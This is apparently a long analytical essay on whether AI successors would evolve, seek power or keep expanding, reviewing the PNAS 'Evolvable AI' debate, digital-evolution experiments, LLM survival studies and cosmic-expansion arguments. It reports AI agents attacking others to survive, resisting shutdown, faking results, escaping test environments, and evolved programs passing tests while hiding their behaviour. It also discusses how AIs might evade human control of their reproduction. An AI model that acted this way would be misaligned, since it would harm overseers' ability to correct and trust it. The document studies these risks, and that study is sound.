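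He rejects instrumental convergence for a different reason. He argues that no physically possible computer could work out the value of every real-world outcome. People can't do this either, yet they still see that money helps with most plans. His argument is therefore more convincing about the drives of today's chatbots than about a future AI that makes long-term plans.

### The exchange in PNAS

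In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned that AI systems may soon emerge whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In a *breeder scenario*, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, as when a company chooses which model to develop further. In an *ecosystem scenario*, AIs reproduce in an open environment and selection arises without human control. This would happen if programs copied themselves from server to server and those best at finding servers left the most copies.

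The distinction resembles the one between domesticated and feral animals, but Müller and colleagues are much more worried that breeding will fail. They argue, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, that any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for whatever escapes it. This is how bacteria became resistant to antibiotics and insects to pesticides. Müller and colleagues therefore want human control of AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete".

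Imperfect control doesn't always have this result. The measles vaccine has never reached everyone, but it has worked since the 1960s, apparently because the virus can't change the parts that antibodies recognise without losing much of its ability to infect cells. Whether AI is more like measles or resistant bacteria depends on how much an AI loses by evading control. If it loses little by hiding, removing 15% of detectable copies only lets undetectable ones replace them. Incomplete control can work indefinitely if an AI loses more by hiding than it gains from seeking power.

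Müller and colleagues give another reason to expect control to weaken. Farmers bred cattle for milk and meat, which didn't help the cattle escape, but AI developers select for intelligence, which could help an AI deceive them. In the model, suppose that people start by removing 15% of the power-seeking variant's copies, but this rate falls by 1% of its current value each round because the AIs get cleverer. After 50 rounds, the rate drops below the 9% threshold. By then the variant has shrunk to about 0.2% of copies, so people might think their control had worked. The variant then recovers and makes up half of all copies by about round 188.

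Intelligence and control can sometimes improve together. Border collies are among the most intelligent dogs, and shepherds bred them to follow commands at a distance. Developers can likewise select AIs for both honesty and ability, and can use AIs to inspect other AIs. But border collies are less intelligent than shepherds, so their example is weak evidence about whether people could control AIs more intelligent than themselves.

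Maarten Boudry responded in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) and in a letter to PNAS, "Domesticated, not feral". He welcomed the evolutionary approach. In his view, natural selection is a proven way to produce selfish creatures, whereas instrumental convergence relies on disputed assumptions about how thinking relates to motivation. But he wrote in Quillette that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. His letter called the PNAS paper's assessment of how close the danger is "overstated".

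In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong. They argued that as AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, and tests may not reveal rare disasters. For example, if an AI fails catastrophically in one task out of a million, a test of 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. If that AI then handled a billion tasks a day, it would fail about a thousand times daily.

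Müller and colleagues also accept that deception might come from training, as Boudry proposes, instead of evolution. They argue that an AI that could deceive people would have power over them, and might use it to gain the ability to reproduce with variation. An ordinary product could then start an ecosystem scenario. This answers the charge of circularity better than Hendrycks's original argument does, because selection only has to explain what happens once a deceptive AI can copy itself, not how deception began. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, although they say that evolution was not responsible.

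The reply also appeals to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Müller and colleagues conclude that people should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. That rule is too strong, because an expert can imagine a disaster from almost any policy, including a heavy-handed ban. The principle makes a much better case for cheap precautions, such as preventing AIs from renting servers on their own. The PNAS authors and Hendrycks share an "intuition" that the danger is urgent, but their agreement adds little independent evidence because the PNAS authors had read Hendrycks and rely on his argument.

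Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, and an article republished by Stuff reports that the PNAS authors think breeder-like control would make a catastrophe less likely. Boudry believes people have this control now and can probably keep it. Müller and colleagues think small gaps in it will widen, particularly as AIs become more intelligent. Boudry's argument is stronger for today's AIs, since companies decide which models to train and sell. It is weaker for the more distant future, because it depends on inspectors keeping pace with systems that improve every year.

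A further letter in PNAS, by Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, points out that regulators need a way to tell when an AI system is leaving the breeder scenario. The letter proposes checking five properties:

- whether the system can create new instances of itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions
- whether it can produce new variants of them
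- whether rewards, sales or the avoidance of shutdown favour some variants
- whether it has access to browsers, cloud servers, robots or similar resources

Rana and Singh also want developers to keep records of each system's ancestry, so that inspectors could trace a harmful trait to its source. These checks would show whether AIs could evolve, but not whether selection would favour those that seek power. For example, a population of AI assistants that competed only to please customers could have all five properties. Regulators would also need to measure which behaviour helps a variant spread, which is the value of $s$ in the model.

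### Once the breeder has lost control

Domestication gives much more reason to expect obedience from AI under human control than from a successor. Once a successor had taken over, people might no longer be able to remove the variants they disliked. Competition among many successors would be something like an ecosystem scenario, while a single successor that controlled all copying could act as its own breeder.

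Habits that people had bred into AI might last for a while, but they could disappear if they became a disadvantage. Dingoes, for example, descend from domestic dogs that reached Australia more than 3,000 years ago, and they now hunt for themselves. Unlike dingoes, a successor could preserve its character by comparing each new copy of itself with the original and deleting any that differ. That would stop accidental changes in its own line, but not prevent a competitor with different traits from outgrowing it.

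## What do digital evolution and present AI systems show?

Since about 1990, researchers have run evolution inside computers, with short self-copying programs in place of animals. These experiments show what copying and competition produce when none of the programs can plan. Companies still choose which language models to copy, as in the breeder scenario, but some models already behave as if they wanted to survive, and researchers disagree about why.

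### Parasites in Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. Thomas Ray, an ecologist, simulated the computer partly so that his programs couldn't escape and spread like viruses. He started with a single 80-instruction program that could only copy itself, and random errors introduced variation. Programs took turns using the processor, with processor time serving as food and memory as living space. Once the memory was mostly full, Tierra deleted old and faulty programs to make room.

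Parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps. A change to one bit could make a program miscalculate its length as 45 instructions, so its offspring lacked the code for copying. These offspring could not reproduce alone, but Tierra let programs run each other's code, so they used the copying code of full-length neighbours. When these hosts became scarce, most parasites could not find copying code nearby and died out. The hosts then recovered.

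Some programs, each 79 instructions long, evolved resistance to parasites, but a 51-instruction parasite then evolved that could get round this resistance. Other programs exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran their code, they took over its processor and used it to copy themselves. These "hyper-parasites" drove the parasites to extinction. Some of their descendants could reproduce only beside similar neighbours, and 27-instruction cheats then invaded these cooperative groups.

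Tierra is good evidence that copying with limited space leads to competition for resources, even among programs without desires. It is much weaker evidence for a trend towards intelligence, because losing abilities was often the best way to spread. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest program had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the original.

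Competition also didn't always produce a single winner. Ray ran 20 sizes of host program together with mutation switched off, and eight sizes were left after 30 million steps. When he added one type of parasite, 15 host sizes were still surviving alongside it after 35 million steps.

Whether programs grew depended on how Ray shared out processor time. Under rules that favoured large programs, one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions. Under neutral rules, programs stayed near 80 instructions for a long time, then jumped to between 400 and 800 and usually stayed there.

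Two communities that kept growing died out, probably because their programs had become too long to copy accurately. At the highest copying error rate Ray normally used, one per 1,000 instructions, the chances of a perfect copy for programs of 80 and 1,400 instructions are

$$0.999^{80}\approx 92\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.999^{1400}\approx 25\%.$$

Expansion can therefore destroy a lineage that doesn't also improve its copying.

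### Rewards along the way

Programs in Tierra gained nothing by calculating anything except where to put their copies. A later system, Avida, can reward programs for solving problems. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how complicated abilities evolve. Each population had 3,600 programs, which at first could only copy themselves. A program got more processor time if it evolved any of nine logical operations. The simplest operation doubled its share, and the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of ones and zeros and marks every position where they match. The shortest program the team could write for it had 19 instructions.

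When all nine operations earned rewards, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When only EQU earned a reward, it evolved in none of 50, although more variants arose in those populations. No particular simpler operation was essential. EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations when one or two of the simpler operations at a time earned no reward.

Not every mutation on the way to EQU was beneficial when it occurred. In one population, the last mutation before EQU appeared cut the program's expected rate of reproduction by more than half. When Lenski and colleagues reversed that mutation in the first program to perform EQU, the program lost the ability.

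The experiment shows that blind selection can produce complex innovations if simpler steps towards them are rewarded. Innovation also brings resources in the experiment, but only because the team wrote the rules that way. The rewards multiply, so a program that performs all nine operations gets $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, times as much processor time as an equally long program that performs none. A tenth operation would bring no extra processor time. A successor in the real world would find many more problems worth solving, but Avida can't show whether it would ever run out of them.

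### Playing dead

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes by Joel Lehman and colleagues, describes a problem that matters for controlling evolving AI. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to stop his programs from getting faster at copying themselves. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed constant for a while, then started to rise.

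The test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those numbers, so they passed the test and then copied quickly in the main population. Ofria switched to random inputs, which helped, but programs then evolved to use their speed-boosting abilities only some of the time. A program that used them half the time had a 50% chance of passing.

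These programs are a real example of the undetectable variants in the earlier model of copying and removal, and they had no intentions. Ofria eventually succeeded by tracking how fast programs in the main population copied themselves and deleting any that outpaced their ancestors. His success is encouraging, but he could see every program and knew exactly what to measure. Companies can't observe an AI's future behaviour as completely, and "seeking power" is much harder to measure than copying speed.

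In many other cases in the collection, programs passed a test without doing the job. Researchers once used evolution to repair a faulty sorting program and checked only whether its output was in order. The evolved program always returned an empty list, which counted as sorted. This kind of innovation lets a program pass its test without becoming more capable in any useful sense.

### Copying without a first copier

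In both Tierra and Avida, a person wrote the first self-copying program. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (*Computational Life*, 2024) started without one. They usually filled a memory with 131,072 strings of 64 random characters, in a language where only ten characters did anything. In each round, the computer joined strings in random pairs, ran each pair as one program, which could overwrite either half, and then separated the halves. Nothing scored or rewarded the strings.

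Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in about 40% of 1,000 runs. Once a good copier exists, it can take over quickly, because 17 doublings turn one copy into 131,072. Each copier gained space by overwriting other strings, so copying and capturing resources were the same act in this system.

The team attributed the first copiers mainly to programs rewriting each other. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, revised this explanation using a detector that could recognise a copier before it spread. The original process tested about 5 million programs on average before a copier appeared. Drawing strings at random, with working instructions making up half the characters, took only about 450,000 tries. Interaction between programs was therefore not an especially good way to find copiers, although copiers needed it to take over.

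The choice of characters and language mattered a great deal. With all 256 possible characters equally likely, it took about 29 million random programs to find one that copied itself. In another language, SUBLEQ, no self-copier appeared. Even in a modified version of SUBLEQ, the shortest one the team could write was 25 characters long, and a particular string of that length turns up about once in $10^{60}$ random tries. Many other strings might also work, but evidently too few for one to appear by chance. Self-copying seems to start easily only where a very short program can do it.

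A modern language model is far too large to arise by chance, but AI systems have copied themselves in experiments when researchers gave them suitable tools.

None of these systems produced general intelligence or unlimited novelty. One possible reason is that they were small. Ray's longest run lasted 2.86 billion steps, which is very short compared with the history of life. But computers have become vastly faster since 1991, and in 2024 Agüera y Arcas and colleagues still listed how much complexity such systems can produce as an open question. Another possible reason is that a program in these small worlds gains little from intelligence once it copies itself well.

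### Agents that can starve

Language models begin with far more knowledge than anything in Tierra, so researchers can test how they behave when the agents they control can die. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models in control of agents in an adapted version of Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents gather food on a grid. Moving used two units of energy, staying put used one, and an agent that ran out died. Agents could also share energy, reproduce, or kill others and take their energy. The instructions explained these rules but did not tell the agents to survive.

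In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. The team also repeated the test with an extra sentence telling each agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Trials with attacks | With the "game" sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| Five other models | 0% | 0% |

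Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the five peaceful models, shared energy in 83% of trials. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the drop in GPT-4o's attacks as a sign that the attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct, since it fought less when it was only playing. This interpretation is hard to accept because one could equally argue that a genuine instinct shouldn't depend on one sentence.

The samples also appear to be small. Every rate is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

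In another test, agents had instructions to fetch treasure within 20 steps. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models always obeyed. When it crossed poison that the instructions described as deadly, four models obeyed in only a third of trials. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still obeyed every time, but they travelled only about half as far as on the safe route, so they probably died before reaching the treasure. Agents that refused may have done so only because dying would have stopped them from completing the task.

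Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but their figures hardly support this. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, while Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Companies have also released much more capable models since their study.

In a related experiment, *The Energy Society* (2026), agents use up a limited resource budget whenever they generate text, and they stop operating when it runs out. Smaller models coped surprisingly well with scarcity, and agents in the competitive version sometimes made recommendations that served themselves. The experiment doesn't replicate the Sugarscape study, where reasoning used no resources, but it also suggests that the setting strongly affects how selfishly models behave.

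*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two better-known studies of self-preservation and rates their evidence as weakly positive. One tested 16 models in crisis scenarios where only a harmful act could protect the model's goal. The other mostly tested a single family of models. Neither tested for subtler behaviour, such as gradually acquiring resources or hiding abilities. They therefore provide little evidence about whether a successor would seek power when nothing was threatening it.

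### Why a model might act to survive

The simplest explanation is that language models imitate the human writing they learn from, in which people facing death usually try to survive. A model given a survival story may continue it as a human author would. Estep, who argues that people are gradually handing agency to AI, thinks imitation explains the reported cases better than any goal of the AI's own. Masumori and Ikegami also trace the behaviour to human text, although they call it an instinct.

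Self-preservation could also be a by-product of training on tasks. Developers reward models for finishing tasks, and an interrupted model gets no reward, so training may strengthen habits such as persisting and getting round obstacles, even where they serve no purpose. A similar effect may explain the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR judged in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how they were scored.

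Instrumental convergence predicts that a model would resist shutdown through means-end reasoning. Like Omohundro's chess robot, the model resists because it couldn't achieve its goal once switched off. Another possible explanation is a stable drive, meaning that the model values its own continued operation in many different situations, whether or not this helps with anything else.

These explanations lead to different forecasts for a successor. Developers might be able to remove imitation or a bad habit by changing the training. Means-end reasoning would probably become more effective as AI became more intelligent, and a stable drive could persist after the AI no longer needed people.

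They can also overlap, because a model might acquire a stable drive by imitating people. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a model on answers that treated its continued operation as worth preserving. The model then argued for keeping itself running in new scenarios. As a university help-desk assistant, it recommended itself throughout an account migration, even though the user kept asking for a short incident note. It did not refuse or deceive anyone. The experiment shows that training on text can produce a fairly general tendency towards self-preservation, but it does not show that ordinary training produces one.

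Researchers could still separate each pair of explanations by changing one feature of the situation.

| Explanations | Test | Result that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation or task training | Test the same model before and after its training on tasks | Imitation should appear before; a by-product should appear only after |
| Imitation or means-end reasoning | Make survival depend on an obscure file that no human story would mention | A model that reasons about means should protect the file |
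| Imitation or stable drive | Give the model a character who is content to die | An imitator should accept shutdown; a model with a drive should resist |
| Task training or means-end reasoning | Make it clear that carrying on would ruin the task | A habit should persist; reasoning should lead the model to stop |
| Task training or stable drive | Announce the shutdown after all the work is finished | Only a drive gives the model a reason to resist |
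| Means-end reasoning or stable drive | Offer a replacement that will pursue the same goal equally well | Only a drive gives the model a reason to object |

The existing results weigh most clearly against the idea that every model has a strong survival drive, since five of the eight Sugarscape models never attacked and three entered poison when asked to. They don't rule out such a drive in particular models. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) links risky behaviour under threat to a self-preservation trait that researchers can measure inside a model. A stable drive would be much more plausible if reducing that trait also reduced resistance across all six tests, while imitation would be the better explanation if resistance fell only in stories about death.

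Outsiders can run some of these tests now, but comparing a model before and after task training requires versions that companies seldom release. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of AI agents acting against users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Even with that access, researchers would also need to look for the same patterns in ordinary use, as Ofria did with his programs, because a model might recognise an artificial scenario and behave differently in it.

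## Could a successor stop expanding or innovating?

Researchers have watched AI systems for months at most, but a successor might last for millions of years. In that time it could lose a drive it started with or acquire a new one. Whether it kept expanding would depend largely on whether it had rivals and how well it preserved its goals.

### Rivals and the frontier

The Scientific American opinion article *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* uses an example of two AI-run countries to explain why we should expect growth to continue. In both, people no longer contribute much to the economy. One country devotes itself to its people's every pleasure, while the other spends less on people and more on acquiring resources and improving its technology. The second country becomes more powerful, and it might take over the first and eventually get rid of its own people.

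If the two economies start equal and grow by 2% and 4% a year, the second will be seven times as large after a century and nearly 50 times as large after two. But the difference in growth lasts only if people's wants grow with the economy. Feeding and housing a population might take half of a small economy's output but only a thousandth of an economy 500 times as large. The generous country would then reinvest almost as large a share of its income as the other. It would still be smaller, which would matter if large countries could easily conquer small ones.

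In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) applied similar reasoning to space colonization. In his model, settlers land at a star, build up resources and launch "seeds", probes that can colonize other stars. Whoever reaches an empty star first gets it.

Suppose that a colony's resources double every nine years. A patient colony waits 100 years, when it can launch 1,000 seeds. One in 100 survives the 20-year flight to a star ten light-years away, so the colony founds ten new ones. A hasty colony leaves after 70 years, when it can launch only 100 seeds, and founds one. Although the patient settlers found more colonies in each generation, the hasty ones spread faster. After 9,000 years, the hasty settlers are 1,000 light-years from home, compared with 750 for the patient ones.

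Hanson concludes that at the leading edge, on average only one of the seeds a colony launches will survive. If more survived, some settlers could give up a little growth for more speed and pull ahead. Settlers at the edge would therefore use nearly all their resources to stay there. If descendants who fell behind kept their ancestors' preferences, they would hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations.

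The model assumes that settlers vary in what they want, act independently and can't enforce claims to empty stars, and that selection has a long time to work. The fastest settlers might not keep most of what they pass, because Hanson allows for slower waves that use what the first wave leaves. A second wave that started from the same place at the same time and travelled at 79% of the first wave's speed would cover about half as much volume, since $0.79^3\approx 0.49$.

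### Expanding first and spending later

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman argued that Hanson's race need not favour agents that value expansion for its own sake, although it seems to. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations, one that wants to fill the universe with happy lives and one that wants only to spread. The first can also spread as fast as possible and wait to create happy lives until there is nothing left to claim.

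Its probes would have to carry instructions about what to do at the end, but any such probe already needs vast technical and astronomical knowledge, as well as fuel, engines and factories. Shulman suggested that the extra instructions might slow a probe by one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light-years, it would fall behind a probe without them by a hundredth of a light-year, which light crosses in less than four days. Chance differences in the distances between stars would matter far more.

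Even this tiny handicap would eventually be decisive if the competition for galaxies could go on forever, but it can't, because the expansion of space carries distant galaxies away too fast for anyone to reach them.

The number of generations matters as well. Settlers who crossed a billion light-years in hops of ten would need 100 million generations. A variant with an advantage of one in a million per generation would then grow, relative to its competitors, by a factor of

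$$(1.000001)^{100{,}000{,}000}\approx e^{100}\approx 10^{43}.$$

With two very long jumps instead, the factor would be 1.000002. *Space races* makes this point against Hanson, arguing that settlement over very long distances involves few generations, so selection has less chance to change how settlers behave.

Hanson accepted that patience could work but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. He added that the goals would have to survive the journey, and that settlers would have to be able to defend their stars, or they could never stop arming. Shulman replied that stars are far apart, and that even an agent that couldn't plan on keeping a star for trillions of years could quickly use up the star's resources for its own purposes.

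His argument makes it harder to infer a successor's final goals from its success. But it gives us more reason to expect expansion, because an agent can have reasons to expand even if it doesn't value expansion. The exceptions are agents whose goals are modest or concern only the near future.

### A single authority

An agreement could end the race to expand before anyone ran out of stars. Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) called one form of such coordination a singleton, which could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could also be a moral code whose followers favoured each other so strongly that everyone else had a reason to join. A world government would not qualify as a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach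 of Earth.

A singleton could stop selection between rivals inside its territory by preventing any from arising, or it could change which behaviour spreads there. But it would still have instrumental reasons to gather resources. A singleton that wanted as many happy lives as possible would need stars to support them, even if no one else wanted those stars.

A singleton could delay expansion, however, and lose little. The galaxies that a near-light-speed probe could reach lie within roughly 16 billion light-years, and that limit shrinks by about one light-year per year. Waiting a million years would put only about 0.02% of those galaxies out of reach. During that time, an observer could not tell whether the singleton was still planning or had given up expansion.

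Bostrom thinks that life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He points to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to states and international institutions. That trend is weak support, since no state has ever come close to ruling the world and many empires have broken up. A singleton spread across the galaxy would be even harder to hold together. A ruler who sent an order to a colony 1,000 light-years away would wait at least 2,000 years for the reply, so the colonies would have to keep to the singleton's goals without supervision.

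### Keeping goals unchanged for a billion years

Digital copying might make it possible for a successor to stop expanding or innovating. *AGI and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI could make it feasible to lock in an institution's goals, meaning to preserve them for an extremely long time.

In a later comment, Finnveden worked out how much storage this might take. He started with a figure for ordinary computer memory, in which each bit has a chance of about $p=1.5\times10^{-11}$ of flipping on any given day. The computer keeps $N$ copies of each bit, and once a day it resets them all to whatever the majority show. An error survives only if most copies flip on the same day. Over $D$ days, the chance of this happening to a particular bit is about

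$$D\binom{N}{(N+1)/2}\,p^{(N+1)/2}.$$

For a billion years, $D$ is 365 billion. A petabyte, which would hold hundreds of thousands of films, contains 8 million billion bits.

| Copies of each bit | Result after a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | Each bit has only a 0.4% chance of never having flipped |
| 3 | About 2 million errors in the petabyte |
| 5 | About a 99.99% chance of no errors at all |

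Earthquakes and careless deletion could destroy a whole store, so Finnveden also assumed five sites, each with a 0.1% chance of being lost on any given day. A lost site would be replaced within a day. The probability that the five sites would never all be lost at once during the whole period would then be about 99.96%. Together the two precautions need 25 times the original storage, which would still be little storage for a few crucial files, such as the minds of the main decision-makers. The scheme also needs a working civilisation to supply electricity and replace old hardware.

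This calculation holds only if the copies fail independently. A software fault that had a one-in-a-billion chance each day of corrupting every copy at once would happen about 365 times in a billion years. Keeping the total risk below 1% would require a daily chance of less than three in 100 trillion, and nobody could test a system long enough to confirm that. An attacker who gained control of the majority vote could also change all five copies.

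Copying a goal perfectly doesn't guarantee that a successor will keep following the original intention either. The text of the American ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" has not changed since 1791, when courts still sentenced thieves to whipping, but courts now interpret it differently. A successor that kept learning might likewise reinterpret a goal such as "protect life" even if the stored text stayed the same. Freezing its interpretation as well would be harder, because today's AI systems don't store their goals separately from the rest of their knowledge.

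Finnveden agrees that competition between several powers could prevent lock-in. But he thinks the competition might also end in a stable compromise, or that each power might become stable on its own if defence were much easier than attack. Lock-in could therefore preserve a successor's original goal, whether that was to fill the galaxy or to stay at home.

### Would everyone have to stop?

Several writers have proposed that advanced civilisations generally stop expanding, usually to explain why humans have not met any. In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum suggested that intelligent civilisations can't sustain exponential growth, so they either grow slowly or grow fast and collapse. They cited the Kung San, hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari Desert, as evidence that intelligence is compatible with slow growth.

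Exponential growth has to stop. If humanity's energy use grew by 2% a year, it would equal the Sun's entire output in about 1,500 years and the galaxy's in about 2,800. Light takes roughly 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so nobody could collect the galaxy's energy in time. But a civilisation limited by the speed of light can still keep expanding. Its volume can grow with the cube of time, which is much slower than exponential growth but would still fill a galaxy. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) discusses a civilisation that grows exponentially at its frontier and levels off in older regions as resources run short.

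Collapse also ends expansion only if it comes early enough. If each colony founds two more before it collapses, the number of colonies keeps growing even though none lasts. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* therefore argues that sustainability can't be the whole explanation for the Fermi paradox if it stops only some civilisations before they begin to settle other stars.

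Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, based a similar proposal on cities. When a city's population doubles, measures such as its economic output more than double, because people have more chances to meet and exchange ideas. One well-known estimate is that output is proportional to population to the power of 1.15. If a city's population grew at a rate proportional to its output, each doubling would take about 10% less time than the one before. A city that first doubled in 50 years would reach infinite size after about 500 years.

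No city can do that, so it must either collapse or find an innovation that resets the process, and the innovations have to come faster and faster. Wong and Bartlett suggest that a planetary civilisation faces the same problem and burns out unless it sees the danger in time and deliberately shifts to what they call homeostasis. *Why have aliens never visited Earth?* quotes them as saying that in this state "cosmic expansion is no longer a goal".

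Falling birth rates ended the runaway growth in Kremer's model without a collapse or a collective decision to stop, which is a reason to doubt that these are the only two possibilities. Colonies light-years apart also could not exchange ideas as quickly as people in a city do. Even if burnout threatened each of a civilisation's planets, it would not threaten them all at the same time.

The futurist John Smart's "transcension hypothesis" holds that advanced civilisations move into ever smaller, denser and more efficient computers, until they live in something like a black hole and have little interest in the space outside. Small computers do have an advantage, since signals take less time to cross them. But chips have been shrinking for more than 50 years, and companies have responded by building more of them and putting them in larger data centres. A black hole also gains mass from whatever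 falls into it, so an intelligence living in one might still want to collect stars.

All three proposals have trouble with exceptions. *The Great Filter* argues that colonists who travel too slowly, stay too long or choose not to replicate become outnumbered by others. Suppose a civilisation has 1,000 independent colonies, each with a 0.1% chance per century of returning to fast growth. The chance that none does is 37% after one century and about 1 in 22,000 after ten.

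The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman saw how demanding this requirement was. In a passage that Hanson quotes, they argued that warlike civilisations destroy themselves with their weapons, so only peaceful ones live long enough to settle the galaxy. They added that this peacefulness must extend "with very high precision, to every state and every individual". A weapon that any individual could use might enforce peacefulness on a single planet, but it would have much less effect on a group that had already left for another star.

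Smart's answer to this objection is that intelligence develops somewhat as an embryo does. Faggella, in *John Smart*, summarises his view that it passes through constrained stages, from chemistry to biology, nervous systems and digital minds. If turning inward is the next stage, every lineage will do it without an agreement. But nobody has seen a lineage reach that stage, and Earth's bacteria never developed nervous systems.

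A singleton would be a more believable way to deal with exceptions, because it could stop them by force. Haqq-Misra and Baum's slow growth, or Wong and Bartlett's homeostasis, could then last even if many citizens wanted to expand. The singleton would have to be in control before the first uncooperative settlers got beyond its reach, because a probe travelling at nearly the speed of light is almost impossible to catch once it has a head start.

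### Stagnation

A successor could stop innovating while it continued to expand. Hanson's settlers do this because he assumes their technology stops improving once they understand the laws of physics and have explored most possible designs. A successor might also stop innovating much earlier, before it had found most of the useful designs.

Bostrom argues that a singleton would be especially at risk of stagnating because it has no neighbours. When one country among many stagnates, others may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, and foreign inventions may still reach it. He suggests that a good singleton could deliberately maintain a variety of societies within itself, and that a machine singleton could use evolutionary methods to increase diversity.

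Such diversity conflicts with exact copying. Commercial bananas show the danger of uniformity. Growers produce them from cuttings, so the plants are nearly identical genetically. Gros Michel, the main export variety until the 1950s, had no resistance to a soil fungus that ruined plantations across Latin America. Growers replaced it with another clone, Cavendish, and a new strain of the fungus now attacks Cavendish too. A population of identical AIs could likewise share a weakness or overlook the same invention.

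Locked-in goals could also slow innovation if a successor restricted research that might change its goals. Finnveden describes an extremely cautious version of this, in which most AIs do narrow jobs, a few work on technology and none does anything resembling ethics or philosophy. This seems to him like a bad idea. Engineering could continue under these rules, but the AIs might have to avoid any question whose answer could affect their goals.

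Some opponents of succession argue that an AI that defeated humanity might then stagnate or die out. In their view, destroying a civilisation is easier than running one, and the abilities an AI needed to defeat humans might not be the ones it needed to keep improving afterwards. Humans, by contrast, come from a line that has kept adapting for billions of years.

Bacteria provide some evidence that short-term success can limit later improvement. For *Second-Order Selection for Evolvability in a Large Escherichia coli Population* (2011), Robert Woods, Richard Lenski and colleagues revived bacteria frozen 500 generations into an evolution experiment. Some came from a line that later took over the population, and others from a line that died out despite being the better competitor at 500 generations. When the team reran evolution many times from both starting points, the eventual winners tended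 to adapt further, apparently because the losers' early mutations made some later ones less useful.

A successor would have options that bacteria lack. It could plan several steps ahead, combine the best parts of unrelated designs, and keep old versions of itself to return to if a promising design turned out to be a dead end. It could also deliberately accept a temporary setback to reach a better design, which the programs in Avida did only by luck.

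Design is therefore a good answer to the claim that a successor could improve only by the slow methods that produced humans. It is a weaker answer if the successor judges improvements badly. An AI too attached to its present form might reject a better replacement, and one too fond of change might gradually wreck abilities it needed. Competitors would soon expose either mistake. Without them, a successor could remain stuck for more than two centuries, as Tokugawa Japan did with its matchlocks, or far longer if no competitor ever appeared.

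## What does the absence of visible alien civilisations tell us?

A successor that kept outgrowing its neighbours should eventually become easy to detect, even if few species produce one. The galaxy is about ten billion years old, and many of its stars are billions of years older than the Sun. Other civilisations could therefore have had a long head start, but nobody has found a convincing sign of one.

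### Why nobody is here

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, started from the observation that no intelligent beings from space live on Earth, which he called Fact A. He imagined a civilisation that sends ships to nearby stars at a tenth of the speed of light, and whose colonies later send out ships of their own. If the settlers never paused, they would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years, and pauses as long as the voyages would roughly double that. Because this is a small part of the galaxy's history, any other civilisation that had set out would almost certainly have done so early enough to be here by now.

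Most other explanations of Fact A depend on what aliens want. They may prefer meditation to travel, for example, or treat Earth as a nature reserve. Hart objected that such an explanation has to hold for every species at every time, and steady-state proposals face the same objection.

In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler replaced Hart's settlers with intelligent machines that copy themselves. A civilisation would need to pay for only a few probes, because the rest would follow "with no further expense to the original species" (quoted in Centauri Dreams, 2026). Tipler thought they could fill the galaxy in 300 million years, which is longer than Hart's settlers would need but only about 3% of the galaxy's age.

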